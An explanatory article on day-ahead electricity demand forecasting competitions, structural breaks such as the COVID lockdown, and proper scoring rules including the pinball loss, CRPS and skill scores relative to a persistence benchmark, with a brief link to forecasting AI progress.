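# Energy forecasting competitions, structural breaks and the scoring of AI progress forecasts

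## Electricity demand forecasts, competitions and structural breaks

Load is the demand for electricity on a network at a given time, measured in kilowatts or megawatts, and load forecasting is estimating it in advance. Grids can store little electricity, so supply has to follow demand from minute to minute, and the companies that run power stations and networks have to plan from forecasts. Since 2012 researchers have organised open competitions in which teams from many countries forecast the load of a real utility, or the output of real wind and solar farms, and the organisers score every team under the same rules. One competition used data from a city that had recently been through the COVID lockdowns, so the competitions are useful for studying what happens to forecasts when the past stops being a reliable guide.

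### Forecasting tomorrow's load

Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues (2022), in *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition*, list the main uses of electricity demand forecasts. Control rooms rely on them, as do the planners who decide which power stations to switch on and how much each should produce. An operator who expects large forecast errors has to keep more generation in reserve, so a better forecast saves money.

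Much of this planning happens one day in advance. A day-ahead forecast covers every hour or half-hour of the next day, and the forecaster has to issue it before the current day ends. In *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (Nikseresht, 2026), the deadline is 10:00 and the forecaster has load data up to that hour, so the target hours are 15 to 38 hours ahead. The last complete day in the data is the day before the forecast is issued.

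Three kinds of information go into most such forecasts: the calendar, the weather and recent load. Ben Taieb and Hyndman (2014), in *A gradient boosting approach to the Kaggle load forecasting competition*, set out a typical model, which took fifth place among 105 teams in 2012. They fitted a separate version for each hour of the day, with the form

load = calendar effects + effect of recent load + effect of temperature + error.

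The calendar part covers the time of year, the day of the week and public holidays. In the zone that Ben Taieb and Hyndman plotted, air conditioning raises demand above about 20°C and heating raises it below about 15°C. Because buildings warm and cool slowly, the model uses the temperatures of the preceding 12 hours and the average of the past week as well as the current temperature. The recent-load part uses demand in the preceding 12 hours, demand at the same hour on the two previous days and average demand over the past seven days. It reflects influences on demand that the calendar and temperature miss, such as a factory closing, and becomes important once conditions change.

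A forecast can be a single number for each hour, say 1,000 MW, or a probability distribution, which forecasters usually express as quantiles. A 90% quantile forecast of 1,100 MW means the forecaster sees a 90% chance that load will stay below 1,100 MW. Deciding how much reserve to hold requires the distribution, because a single number doesn't show how large the error might be. Even a good range for each separate hour can mislead, because errors in neighbouring hours tend to go the same way. A pumped-storage plant, which pumps water uphill and releases it to generate power, has to cover the accumulated error of a whole day. When Nikseresht scheduled reserves without accounting for this tendency, the reserves broke the plants' energy limit on 36.7% of days in New England data and 57.5% in Mid-Atlantic data. Accounting for it cut the figures to 4.1% and 8.5%.

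In a blog post (Hong 2014, *forecasting backcasting*), Tao Hong, the engineer at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte who led several of the competitions, distinguished ex ante from ex post forecasts. An ex ante forecast uses only what the forecaster knew at the time, including imperfect weather forecasts, while an ex post forecast uses the weather that actually occurred. Only ex ante forecasts are genuine forecasts. Ex post tests are useful for separating the quality of the load model from the quality of the weather forecast, which is why Nikseresht chose one. But their errors will usually be smaller than those an operator would see.

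### What a competition fixes

Papers on energy forecasting multiplied in the 2010s, and about half of them dealt with electricity demand. Farrokhabadi and colleagues point out that many researchers tested new methods on their own data, chose the test period and forecast horizon themselves, and often published neither the data nor the settings. Readers could not tell whether a reported improvement would hold on another network. In *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024*, Browell, van der Meer and colleagues (2025) also raise concerns about misreporting and data leakage, where information from the test period gets into the model.

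A forecasting competition gives every team the same historical data, deadline and scoring method, and a third party does the scoring. Teams still differ in skill, so a leaderboard reflects how well people use their methods more than how good the methods are.

The best-known series is the Global Energy Forecasting Competition (GEFCom), which Hong and collaborators ran three times with the IEEE, the international society of electrical engineers. *Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2012* (Hong, Pinson and Fan, 2014) describes the first edition, which had one track for load and another for wind power. The table lists the main competitions since then.

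| Competition | Target | Type of forecast | Release of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEFCom2012 | Hourly load in 20 zones of a US utility; wind power | Single numbers | Load track: one block, with eight weeks cut out of it and a ninth to forecast |
| GEFCom2014 | Load, electricity price, wind power, solar power | Probabilistic | Load track: 15 rounds, each a month ahead |
| GEFCom2017 | Load of New England and its zones; in the final, a few hundred delivery points of a US utility | Probabilistic | Real-time rounds for the next month in the qualifying match |
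| IEEE DataPort post-COVID competition, 2021 | Hourly load of a metropolitan area | Single numbers | Daily, for 30 days |
| BigDEAL Challenge, 2022 | Size, timing and shape of daily load peaks | Single numbers | One block in the qualifying match; six rounds in the final |
| HEFTCom, 2024 | Half-hourly output of wind and solar farms in Great Britain, and bids for selling it | Nine quantiles, from 10% to 90% | Live, with daily submissions for three months |

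Hong, Xie and Black (2019) note in *Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2017* that GEFCom2017 was the first competition in the series to ask for forecasts of a future that nobody had yet observed. Under the rules in the IEEE Working Group on Energy Forecasting's *GEFCom2017 Hierarchical Probabilistic Load Forecasting* (2016), organisers ranked teams by how much their quantile scores improved on that of a simple benchmark forecast. HEFTCom, the 2024 wind and solar competition, scored quantiles with the pinball loss, which penalises misses above and below the quantile differently.

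Live competitions are harder work for entrants, and many drop out. The 2021 competition drew 239 registrations; 37 teams entered the evaluation period and 20 completed it. More than 170 teams registered for HEFTCom, of which 66 made a submission and 24 lasted to the end. Browell and colleagues observed that teams typically left after a poor start, so the final table favours teams that did well early. The BigDEAL Challenge, hosted by Hong's laboratory, deliberately cut its field with a qualifying match. *BigDEAL Challenge 2022 Qualifying Match Results* (Hong and Shukla, 2022) reports that 78 teams signed up and 14 reached the final by beating the organisers' benchmark on at least one track.

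Competitions continued in 2025 and 2026, mostly on narrower problems. The *2025 PG&E Energy Analytics Challenge* asked teams to forecast a full year of hourly load in San Diego from the previous three years, 2020 to 2022, which included the pandemic. The organisers hid both the place and the years from the teams. The Polytechnic of Porto ran a 2025 contest on the electricity use of a single smart building, with 24 hourly values due on each of five days. In 2026 the IISE, a professional body of industrial engineers, moved to forecasting power outages in extreme weather. A Belgian project, described in *Collaborative forecasting platform* (2026), has no fixed end date. Forecasters of offshore wind and solar power compete continuously for payment, and the platform combines their forecasts into one. The paper reports that in tests the combined forecast reduced the typical error by 6–8% compared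 with the operational forecasts then in use.

### Blocks of data and daily data

The last column of the table matters because organisers of the GEFCom load tracks released data in blocks. *GEFCom2014 load forecasting data* (Hong, 2017) describes the 2014 version, in which teams began with 69 months of hourly load data, forecast the whole of the next month, then received another instalment of data and forecast again. A team forecasting the twentieth of a month therefore had no load data for any day of that month. At best, it could learn how load responds to the calendar and the weather, and assume that this response would not change.

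Farrokhabadi and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they conclude that block release ruled out recent load as an input. Ben Taieb and Hyndman used it in 2012 by forecasting one day of a missing week and feeding that forecast into the model for the next day. They also ran a second model backwards in time from the data after each gap and blended the two forecasts, which no grid operator could do. By the end of a week, though, the "recent load" in the forward run is the model's own output, which cannot show that demand has moved.

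In the post-COVID competition, the organisers released 24 more hours of load each day, up to 8:00 in the morning, together with weather forecasts, and teams had about a day to submit 24 values for the following day. The data were historical, with submissions running from 15 March to 13 April 2021 for target days from 18 January to 16 February, but the teams' routine was close to a control room's. All the teams used the new data to retrain or update their models, which Farrokhabadi and colleagues call a marked contrast with the methods that won earlier competitions. Daily release allows forecasts to recover from an unexpected change, whereas block release mostly rewards modelling stable conditions well, so a method can win under it without showing that it can adapt.

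### Structural breaks

A structural break is a lasting change in the process that produces the data, so that relationships learned from the past no longer hold. Economists have the most developed theory of it. In the standard model that Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, review, the data fall into regimes. The coefficients of a regression stay fixed within each regime and some or all of them change at its boundary. A simple version for electricity would be

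load at time *t* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × temperature + error,

and a break is a date on which *a*, *b*, *c* or the typical size of the error takes a new value.

A change in *a* is a shift in level. In the 2012 data, for example, demand in one of the 20 zones jumped in 2008. Ben Taieb and Hyndman measured the jump, removed it before fitting their model and added it back to the forecasts. The lockdown of March 2020 changed the weekly pattern of demand as well as its level. In *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation*, Ziel (2022), who came third in the post-COVID competition, describes a drop in overall load and a badly disturbed weekly profile, followed by a slow recovery.

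A change in *b* is a shift in slope, meaning load grows at a different rate from before. In *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, the International Energy Agency forecasts such a shift worldwide, with yearly additions to demand from 2026 to 2030 averaging 50% more than over the past decade. A slope break is easy to miss at first because the old and new trends start from the same point and take time to separate.

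A change in *c* alters the effect of an input. If many households replace gas boilers with electric heating, each degree of cold adds more load than it used to. Nikseresht's model allows for this by giving every regime its own level and sensitivity to heat and cold. The error can also change while the average stays the same, in which case a forecaster's central estimate may remain sound while the range around it becomes too narrow or too wide. Several of these changes can happen at once. In the competition city, the average, peak and variance of load all fell sharply between about February and June 2020.

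The damage a break does depends on how a method uses history. *SynForecast* (2026) compared three methods on 300 artificial monthly series, each with and without a single sudden shift in level. Repeating last year's value for the same month went wrong only if the break fell within the last year of data. A neural network that takes the latest 18 months as input was barely affected by older breaks but lost a lot of accuracy after recent ones. Exponential smoothing, which weights the past by age and was fitted to the whole series, lost a little accuracy from any break six or more months old, and handled a six-month-old break far better than the other two methods. Recent breaks did the most damage to all three methods, and a forecaster working through a crisis always faces a recent break.

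Recent breaks are also the hardest to identify. Most of the methods that Casini and Perron cover work in retrospect. They try every way of dividing the series into regimes and keep the division with the smallest squared errors. Each regime has to span some minimum share of the data, so they cannot find a break from last week. Nikseresht adds that load forecast errors are persistent, with a run of overestimates often lasting for days, and that a standard statistical criterion that ignores this persistence will detect breaks that never happened. Forecasters can instead monitor the errors as they come in and raise an alarm when they suspect a break. Those who want fewer false alarms have to wait longer for a true one, and the wait grows as the errors become more persistent.

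### Extreme events in an unchanged process

A heatwave can push load to a record without any structural break. Meteorologists define heatwaves relative to past temperatures. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026), for example, defines one as three or more consecutive days with maximum temperatures above the 95th percentile for that calendar month. *Nonlinear Temperature Sensitivity of Residential Electricity Demand* (2025) points out that cooling needs build up with prolonged exposure, so load rises with the duration of the heat as well as its intensity. A model can learn both effects from earlier hot spells. Load can also vary widely without a break. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) reports hourly loads on the Texas grid from 29,360 to 85,435 MW between 2018 and 2025, around a growth trend of only about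 1.7% a year.

In practice, the two cases differ in the errors that follow. Once a heatwave passes, a model fitted to earlier years is about as accurate as it was before. After a break, the model keeps making errors, often in the same direction, until someone refits it or it updates itself. During the event the two can look identical, because a model may fail in a heatwave simply for lack of similar days to learn from. An extreme event can also cause a break. A hot summer is an extreme value of an input, but if it leads a million households to buy air conditioners, it permanently changes how load responds to temperature.

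Forecasters of AI progress face the same difficulty. They predict, for example, what score the best model will reach on a fixed test by a given date, how much revenue an AI company will earn in a year, or when a certain capability will first appear. Many extrapolate from the recent rate of change, which a new training method or a surge in spending can alter as abruptly as a lockdown alters electricity demand.

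## How forecasts are scored

A scoring rule turns each forecast and its outcome into a number so that forecasts can be compared. Energy forecasters usually define scores as penalties, so lower is better. The rule also shapes the forecasts, because teams that know the rule will submit whatever they expect to score best. Some popular rules reward forecasters for submitting forecasts they don't believe.

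### Single-number forecasts

The simplest score is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the misses in megawatts, regardless of whether the forecasts were too high or too low. The mean squared error squares each miss before averaging, so one miss of 100 MW counts as much as four of 50 MW. The mean absolute percentage error divides each miss by the actual load.

The three scores can favour different forecasts from the same person. Suppose a forecaster sees a 45% chance that tomorrow's peak load will be 900 MW, a 25% chance that it will be 1,000 MW and a 30% chance that a heatwave will push it to 1,400 MW. The table gives this forecaster's expected penalty for three possible submissions.

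| Submitted forecast | Absolute error | Squared error | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 MW | 175 MW | 77,500 | 13.2% |
| 1,000 MW | 165 MW | 52,500 | 13.6% |
| 1,075 MW | 195 MW | 46,875 | 17.6% |

Expected absolute error is lowest at 1,000 MW, the median of the forecaster's beliefs, which load is as likely as not to reach. Expected squared error is lowest at the mean, 1,075 MW, even though the forecaster is certain that load will not equal that value. Expected percentage error is lowest at 900 MW, because a miss of a given size is a larger percentage of a low outcome, so accuracy on low outcomes matters more than accuracy on high ones.

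*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) shows that some error measures can rank an uninformed forecaster above a well-informed one. It simulates 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and three people forecasting them. The statistician knew how the data arose and always forecast the true mean for the day, while the optimist always said 5 and the pessimist always said 0.05. The statistician won on squared error, with 5.07 against the pessimist's 7.61. But the pessimist narrowly won on absolute error, by 0.96 to 0.97, and won on percentage error by a factor of 18. The simulated values were often close to zero, where percentage errors can become very large. A forecast below the actual value can't miss by more than 100%, but one above it can, so the best strategy under percentage error was to forecast as small a number as possible.

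Electricity load stays far from zero, so the bias is milder there, but absolute error still rewards the median. The statistician lost because she reported a mean when the score rewarded a median. Gneiting recommends that whoever asks for forecasts either announce the score in advance or name the quantity they want, such as the mean or the median, and then use a score that fits it.

In *Evaluation of Wind Power Forecasts* (2020), Messner, Pinson and colleagues found the same effect in wind power data from GEFCom2014. They fitted one simple model of a wind farm's output three times, minimising a different kind of error each time, and tested the results on 6,789 later hours. Each version came first, or tied for first, on the measure used to fit it. The version fitted to absolute error had an MAE of 13.5% of the farm's capacity, against 14.3% for the version fitted to squared error. Someone hiring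 a forecasting company therefore needs to know what errors cost them. If the cost is proportional to the size of the miss, MAE is the natural choice. Squared error suits users whose costs rise faster than the size of the miss, which Messner and colleagues consider rare in wind power.

Percentage error has another drawback when the level of demand changes. If a lockdown cuts load from 1,000 MW to 800 MW, a 50 MW miss rises from 5% to 6.25% of load, so the model appears a quarter worse although its error in megawatts is the same. Record load in a heatwave makes the same miss look smaller. Percentage error makes it possible to compare networks of different sizes, and 44–52% of businesses used it in three surveys between 1995 and 2007 that Gneiting cites. For a single network, MAE in megawatts is easier to interpret across a structural break.

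### Probabilities and proper scores

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a forecast of a yes-or-no event, such as whether tomorrow's load will exceed 1,000 MW. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 70% gets a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

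Suppose the forecaster really believes 70% and is wondering what to say. If they say *p*, their expected penalty is

0.7 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.3 × *p*² = 0.21 + (*p* − 0.7)².

If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening and forecasts a probability *p*, the expected Brier penalty is 0.21 + (*p* − 0.7)². The penalty is lowest, at 0.21, when *p* is 0.7. It rises to 0.22 for a forecast of 60%, 0.25 for 90%, and 0.30 for 100%. The same reasoning applies to any other probability, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe.

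Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting something other than their true belief, and strictly proper if doing so always makes it worse. The Brier score is strictly proper.

Counting hits is proper but not strictly proper. A forecast scores a hit if the outcome it rated more likely occurs. A forecaster who believes an outcome has a 70% chance therefore expects to score a hit 70% of the time whether they report 51%, 70% or 100%. Misreporting doesn't improve their expected score, but the rule doesn't penalize exaggeration either, so it gives them no incentive to be honest.

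It can also hide a useless forecast when the event is rare. Messner and colleagues considered a wind farm operator who wants to repair turbines in hours with no output. Their statistical model correctly predicted whether there would be output in 6,193 of 6,789 hours, while a crude rule based on forecast wind speed was right in 6,096. But the statistical model identified only one of the 594 hours with no output. The crude rule identified 206 and, despite 305 false alarms, would have been far more useful to the repair crew.

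Some reasonable-looking scores reward exaggeration. The linear score is the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect to score 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 by saying so, and 0.70 by claiming it is certain. Gneiting and Raftery tested several scores on 16,015 two-day-ahead forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each based on five runs of a weather model. The typical error was about one and a half times the spread among the runs, so accurate ranges had to be wider than the raw spread. The researchers multiplied the spread by a range of factors to find which gave the best average score. Four proper scores were best at factors between 1.6 and 2.4. The linear score was best at 0.05, which means claiming almost no uncertainty. A related score that meteorologists had used was best at 0.02.

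The log score is another strictly proper rule. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how heavily it penalizes confident misses, such as giving a high probability to an event that doesn't happen.

| Stated probability | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
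| 99.9% | 1.00 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

The Brier score barely distinguishes between 99% and 99.9%, while the log score adds the same amount to the penalty for a wrong forecast with every tenfold increase in confidence. The log score therefore suits cases where the difference between a 1-in-100 and a 1-in-1,000 risk matters. However, one very bad forecast can decide a ranking, and a forecaster who says 100% and is wrong once has an infinite average permanently. Of the four proper scores in the air pressure test, the log score gave its best result at the widest ranges. Gneiting and Raftery attribute this to a few cases where the weather model runs happened to agree closely and were wrong.

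### Quantiles and the pinball loss

The standard score for a quantile forecast is the pinball loss. For a forecast *q* of the quantile at level *a* (0.9 for the 90% quantile) and an outcome *y*, the loss is

- *a* × (*y* − *q*) if the outcome is at or above the forecast;
- (1 − *a*) × (*q* − *y*) if the outcome is below it.

If the outcome is 100 MW, a 90% quantile forecast of 80 MW is 20 MW too low and receives a penalty of 0.9 × 20 = 18. A forecast of 120 MW is 20 MW too high and receives a penalty of 0.1 × 20 = 2. The penalty is larger for a forecast that is too low because load should exceed a 90% quantile only one time in ten. For a 10% quantile, the two penalties are reversed. For the 50% quantile, both are 10, which is half the absolute error.

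To see why the true quantile gives the lowest expected loss, imagine raising the forecast by 1 MW. If load turns out below the forecast, the change costs 0.1 more. If load turns out above it, the change saves 0.9. Write *P* for the probability that load falls below the current forecast. The expected change in the loss is

0.1 × *P* − 0.9 × (1 − *P*) = *P* − 0.9.

While *P* is under 0.9 this is negative, so raising the forecast lowers the expected loss. Once *P* passes 0.9, raising the forecast increases it. The expected loss is therefore lowest where load has exactly a 90% chance of falling below the forecast, which is the definition of the 90% quantile. For example, if load is equally likely to be anywhere between 900 and 1,100 MW, the 90% quantile is 1,080 MW and the expected loss there is 9.0. The expected loss is 11.25 for a forecast of 1,050 MW and 10 for a forecast of 1,100 MW.

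An operator who pays nine times as much for each megawatt of shortage as for each megawatt of surplus has costs proportional to the 90% pinball loss, and so should plan for the 90% quantile. Messner and colleagues recommend this loss for electricity markets where shortage and surplus have different prices.

Gneiting and Raftery also proved that the pinball loss is one of a larger family of proper scores for quantiles. The loss stays proper if the scorer first applies any increasing function to both the forecasts and the outcomes. Taking logarithms, for instance, makes the score depend on the ratio between forecast and outcome, so a 10% overestimate counts the same at any level of demand. This keeps the main advantage of percentage error without the pull towards low forecasts, because the median remains the best single number to submit.

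### From quantiles to a whole distribution

A single quantile gives only one point of the forecast distribution, so organisers score the whole distribution by asking for many quantiles and averaging the pinball loss over them. As the number of quantiles grows, twice this average approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

CRPS has a second definition, which starts from the Brier score. A forecast distribution for tomorrow's load implies a probability that load will be at most 900 MW, another that it will be at most 901 MW, and so on for every threshold. Each of these is a yes-or-no forecast with its own Brier score. Adding up the Brier scores over all thresholds gives CRPS, or in symbols

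CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*,

where *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that load will be at most *z*, and the second term is 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) derives both the threshold version and the quantile version from one general formula.

The threshold and quantile versions of the score give the same result, which is easy to check for a forecast with no uncertainty. Suppose the forecaster is certain that load will be 120 MW and it turns out to be 100 MW. For every threshold between 100 and 120 MW, the forecast gave zero probability to load being at or below the threshold, which it was, so the Brier score is 1. For all other thresholds it is 0. The sum over thresholds is 20, the same as the absolute error. In the quantile version, all quantiles equal 120, so the pinball loss averages 10 over all levels, and twice that is also 20.

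If the forecaster had instead given equal chances to 90 MW and 120 MW, the forecast probability would be one half between those values. The Brier score would then be 0.25 at each threshold across the 30 MW span, giving a CRPS of 7.5, compared with 20 for the forecast that expressed no uncertainty.

CRPS is measured in megawatts and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number, so a team that submits a distribution can be compared directly with one that submits a point. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a review of the theory, lists CRPS alongside the Brier and log scores as strictly proper. CRPS also rewards forecasts for being close to the outcome. The log score depends only on the probability placed on the exact outcome, so a forecast concentrated 5 MW away from the truth can score as badly as one concentrated 500 MW away.

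### The scoring of GEFCom2014

Hong (2014) described GEFCom2014 as the first probabilistic forecasting competition in the power and energy industry. Its four tracks attracted 581 participants from 61 countries (Hong, Pinson and colleagues, 2016, *Probabilistic energy forecasting*). Rob Hyndman, one of the organisers, writes in *Global energy forecasting competitions*, a post on his blog Hyndsight, that they chose the pinball loss because they needed to judge whole distributions. A measure such as MAE would have scored only the central estimate.

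In the load track, teams had to submit 99 quantiles, from 1% to 99%, for every hour of the following month, which makes 71,280 numbers for a 30-day month. The organisers averaged the loss over all quantiles and hours to get one figure per task. *A hybrid model of kernel density estimation and quantile regression* (Haben and Giasemidis, 2016), written by one of the winning teams, describes the rest of the design. The first three of the 15 tasks were for practice and the other 12 counted, one a week. For each task the organisers calculated each team's percentage improvement on a benchmark forecast that repeated the previous year's load. Later tasks carried more weight in the final average. The top team's weighted improvement was 50.8%, and Haben and Giasemidis's was 48.5%.

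The benchmark gave the same number for all 99 quantiles, so its forecasts expressed no uncertainty. Its average loss was therefore exactly half its average absolute error, and a team could beat it with a better central estimate, sensible ranges, or both. Over tasks 2 to 8, the benchmark's average loss was 15.28, while the best method that Haben and Giasemidis later tried on those tasks averaged 8.61.

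Much of that improvement came from quantile regression, which fits each quantile separately by choosing the values that would have had the lowest pinball loss in the past. The team trained it on the same loss that the organisers used for judging. Forecasters can do this when organisers announce the score, as Gneiting advises. The team's version used only a trend and seasonal patterns, fitted to 500 days of data. It would have scored 10.36 in task 4 and beaten the top entry, but they had not yet developed it. Haben and Giasemidis had instead set the parameters of a more elaborate method for January using December 2010, which had been unusually cold. They suspect that other teams did the same, since most scored badly.

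Later energy competitions kept the pinball loss but varied how they used it. Browell (2020), in *Quantile combination for the EEM20 wind power forecasting competition*, describes a contest of six tasks, each covering two months, in which a team's final score was the average of its best five. Dropping the worst task keeps one mishap, such as a software fault, from ruining an entry. It also removes the penalty for a model that fails badly in one unusual period, and makes it less risky to gamble on a confident forecast.

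### Calibration and sharpness

A good probabilistic forecast is calibrated and sharp. Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often things happen. If a forecaster's 90% quantiles are calibrated, electricity load stays below them on about 90% of occasions. Sharpness means that the forecast ranges are narrow. It depends only on the forecasts, not on what happens, so a sharp forecast can be completely wrong. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, argue that forecasters should give the narrowest ranges they can while staying calibrated.

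Their simulation shows why calibration is not enough. Each of its 10,000 rounds drew a "state of the weather" and then an outcome scattered around it. An ideal forecaster knew the state and the amount of scatter. A climatological forecaster ignored the state and always issued the long-run distribution, like someone who gives the same load range for every day of the year. An unfocused forecaster knew the state but blurred it with a random bias. A fourth forecaster chose one of three students at random to make each forecast, and each student was wrong in a different way.

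| Forecaster | Share of outcomes inside the 90% range | Average width of the range | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Three students | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

All four would have passed a check of how many outcomes fell inside the range. The widths and CRPS differed between them, and the log score ranked them in the same order.

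With real forecasts, the coverage of a single range can also mislead. Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods of forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm on the Oregon–Washington border, over 5,136 hours in 2003. A standard time-series model looked better calibrated on the 90% range than a model that switched between weather regimes, because its range contained 90.4% of outcomes, against 88.4%. But its 50% range was too wide and contained 55.6% of outcomes, against 51.2% for the regime-switching model. Looking at the whole distribution, they judged the regime-switching model the best calibrated of the three. It was also the sharpest, with 90% ranges that averaged 5.31 metres per second wide, against 6.55 for the standard model. Its CRPS was lower, and so better, at 0.97 against 1.12.

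The interval score is a proper score for a central range that combines width and coverage in one number, where lower is better. For a 90% range, it is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. A range of 900 to 1,100 MW scores 200 if load lands inside it and 400 if load reaches 1,110 MW. A range of 850 to 1,150 MW scores 300 in both cases. The factor of 20 follows from the pinball loss, since the interval score is 20 times the sum of the pinball losses for the 5% and 95% quantiles.

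Improvised scores that combine coverage and width tend to fail. One such score, CWC, multiplies the average width by a penalty if coverage falls short. *Discussion of Prediction intervals*, a critical comment on CWC, points out that simple, well-known scoring rules were already available. Because a range of zero width makes the product zero, a forecaster could get the best possible CWC score by submitting single points that almost never come true.

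Checking coverage first and then comparing widths can still mislead. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series whose volatility kept changing and compared 95% ranges from different rules, all with coverage close to 95%. The rule with the narrowest average width, 3.79, shrank its range to a single point whenever volatility was highest, which is when a user would most need a warning. Ranges taken from the true distribution had an average width of 4.00 but a better (lower) interval score, 9.55 against 10.64.

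CRPS combines both qualities in one number, so two forecasters with the same score may have different faults. One may give ranges that are too wide and the other ranges that are too narrow. A network operator would want to know which, and that still requires separate checks, such as plots of stated against observed frequencies.

### What a proper score leaves open

Under a proper score, forecasters expect to score best by reporting what they believe. Several scores are proper, though, and the choice among them can change the ranking. In the air pressure test, widening the ranges by a factor of 1.62 gave the best CRPS, while a factor of 2.41 gave the best log score, so two teams using those factors would have swapped places depending on the score.

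The best-scoring forecast also does not always earn the most money. *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions* (2024) compares ways of choosing among models of electricity prices. It then uses forecasts from the winners under each ranking to run a battery, buying in the hour with the lowest forecast price and selling in the hour with the highest. Ranking the models by how well their quantiles covered prices in the trading hours brought the highest profit. Coverage alone is a poor general score, as the four simulated forecasters show, but this battery's profit depended on a few hours a day, which had little weight in an average over all hours.

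Propriety also doesn't determine which period to score. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to the same set of situations, since some places and seasons are harder to forecast than others. An MAE from a mild spring is therefore hard to compare with one from a stormy autumn. Organisers try to correct for differences in difficulty by measuring improvement over a benchmark. Some analysts score only the days of a shock, which creates other problems.

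The test period also has to be long enough. When Messner and colleagues scored their three wind models on only the first 200 hours of the test data, the version fitted to squared error had the lowest MAE, 12.9% of capacity against 14.0% for the version fitted to absolute error. Over the full 6,789 hours, the order reversed. Two hundred hourly forecasts cover about eight days, and because errors in neighbouring hours are similar, they contain much less information than 200 independent tests. A company that issues one forecast a day needs more than six months to collect 200 forecasts.

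Finally, a method that scored well on past tasks may do badly on later ones. Haben and Giasemidis chose the weights for their last submissions by pinball loss on earlier tasks, which is a sensible procedure with a proper score. The combination was their best method in tasks 12 to 14, with an average loss of 5.36. In task 15, which covered December, it scored 9.55, while the simplest method they had started with would have scored 7.84 and beaten the winning entry's 8.23.

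## Benchmarks and what a ranking can show

The winners of the 2021 post-COVID competition had an MAE of 10.84 MW. Judging that figure requires knowing the size of the load and the error of a trivial forecast on the same days. The next two teams scored 11.85 and 11.89 MW, close enough that their order might have reversed in a different month. The competition is a good case for studying both how to judge an error and how far to trust a ranking, because the organisers published their benchmark forecast, their rules and their tests of the ranking.

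### A month of daily forecasts

The target was the hourly load of one unnamed city. It averaged about 1.1 GW, so the winning error was about 1% of load. Teams forecast 30 days in January and February 2021, one day at a time and 16 to 40 hours ahead, and Farrokhabadi and colleagues ranked them by MAE. Teams could be disqualified for using outside data, according to Farrokhabadi's web page for the competition, *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*.

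Hiding the city made it harder to look up the answers, but it also took away information that a real control room has. Ziel had no holiday calendar and had to find public holidays by inspecting the load curve. In *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (2021), the winners, de Vilmarest and Goude, mention that a published index of lockdown severity, which the rules did not allow, might have helped their models judge when to adapt faster.

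The first target day came ten months after the lockdown break, and teams could learn from all the data since then. The competition therefore tested forecasting after a break. Farrokhabadi and colleagues caution that it is unclear whether the same methods would work if a new shock occurred.

### The benchmark forecast and the skill score

The organisers' benchmark was a persistence forecast, which copied the load of the most recent complete day of the same type (weekday, Saturday or Sunday). At 8:00 on a Tuesday, the last complete weekday is Monday, so the forecast for Wednesday was Monday's load. The forecasts for Monday and Tuesday copied the previous Friday, and those for Saturday and Sunday copied the same day a week earlier. The benchmark used no weather data and had no parameters to fit. Its MAE was 15.52 MW.

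The skill score expresses a team's error relative to the benchmark's:

skill = (benchmark's error − team's error) / (benchmark's error − error of a perfect forecast).

A perfect forecast has an MAE of zero, so for MAE the formula reduces to 1 − (team's MAE / benchmark's MAE). The winners' skill was 1 − 10.84/15.52, or 30%, so their MAE was 30% lower than the benchmark's. Skill is zero for a team that matches the benchmark and negative for one that does worse. The table gives the final standings, with skill calculated from the published MAEs.

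| Rank | MAE (MW) | Skill | Missed days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.84 | 30% | 0 |
| 2 | 11.85 | 24% | 0 |
| 3 | 11.89 | 23% | 0 |
| 4 | 12.28 | 21% | 1 |
| 5 | 12.32 | 21% | 0 |
| 6 | 13.95 | 10% | 0 |
| 7 | 14.20 | 8% | 0 |
| 8 | 14.26 | 8% | 0 |
| 9 | 14.58 | 6% | 2 |
| 10 | 15.38 | 1% | 3 |
| Benchmark | 15.52 | 0% | – |
| 11 to 19 | 15.59 to 21.44 | 0% to −38% | 0 to 5 |
| 20 | 66.89 | −331% | 0 |

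Half of the 20 teams that finished did worse than a rule that anyone could apply in a spreadsheet.

The same check is useful for the inputs to a forecast. De Vilmarest and Goude tested the temperature forecasts supplied with the data, which had an average error of 3.00°C over 2020. Reusing the temperature from one or two days earlier gave an error of 2.11°C, so the supplied forecasts had negative skill. The winners corrected them statistically and reduced the error to 1.69°C, which gave them an advantage over any team that used the forecasts uncorrected.

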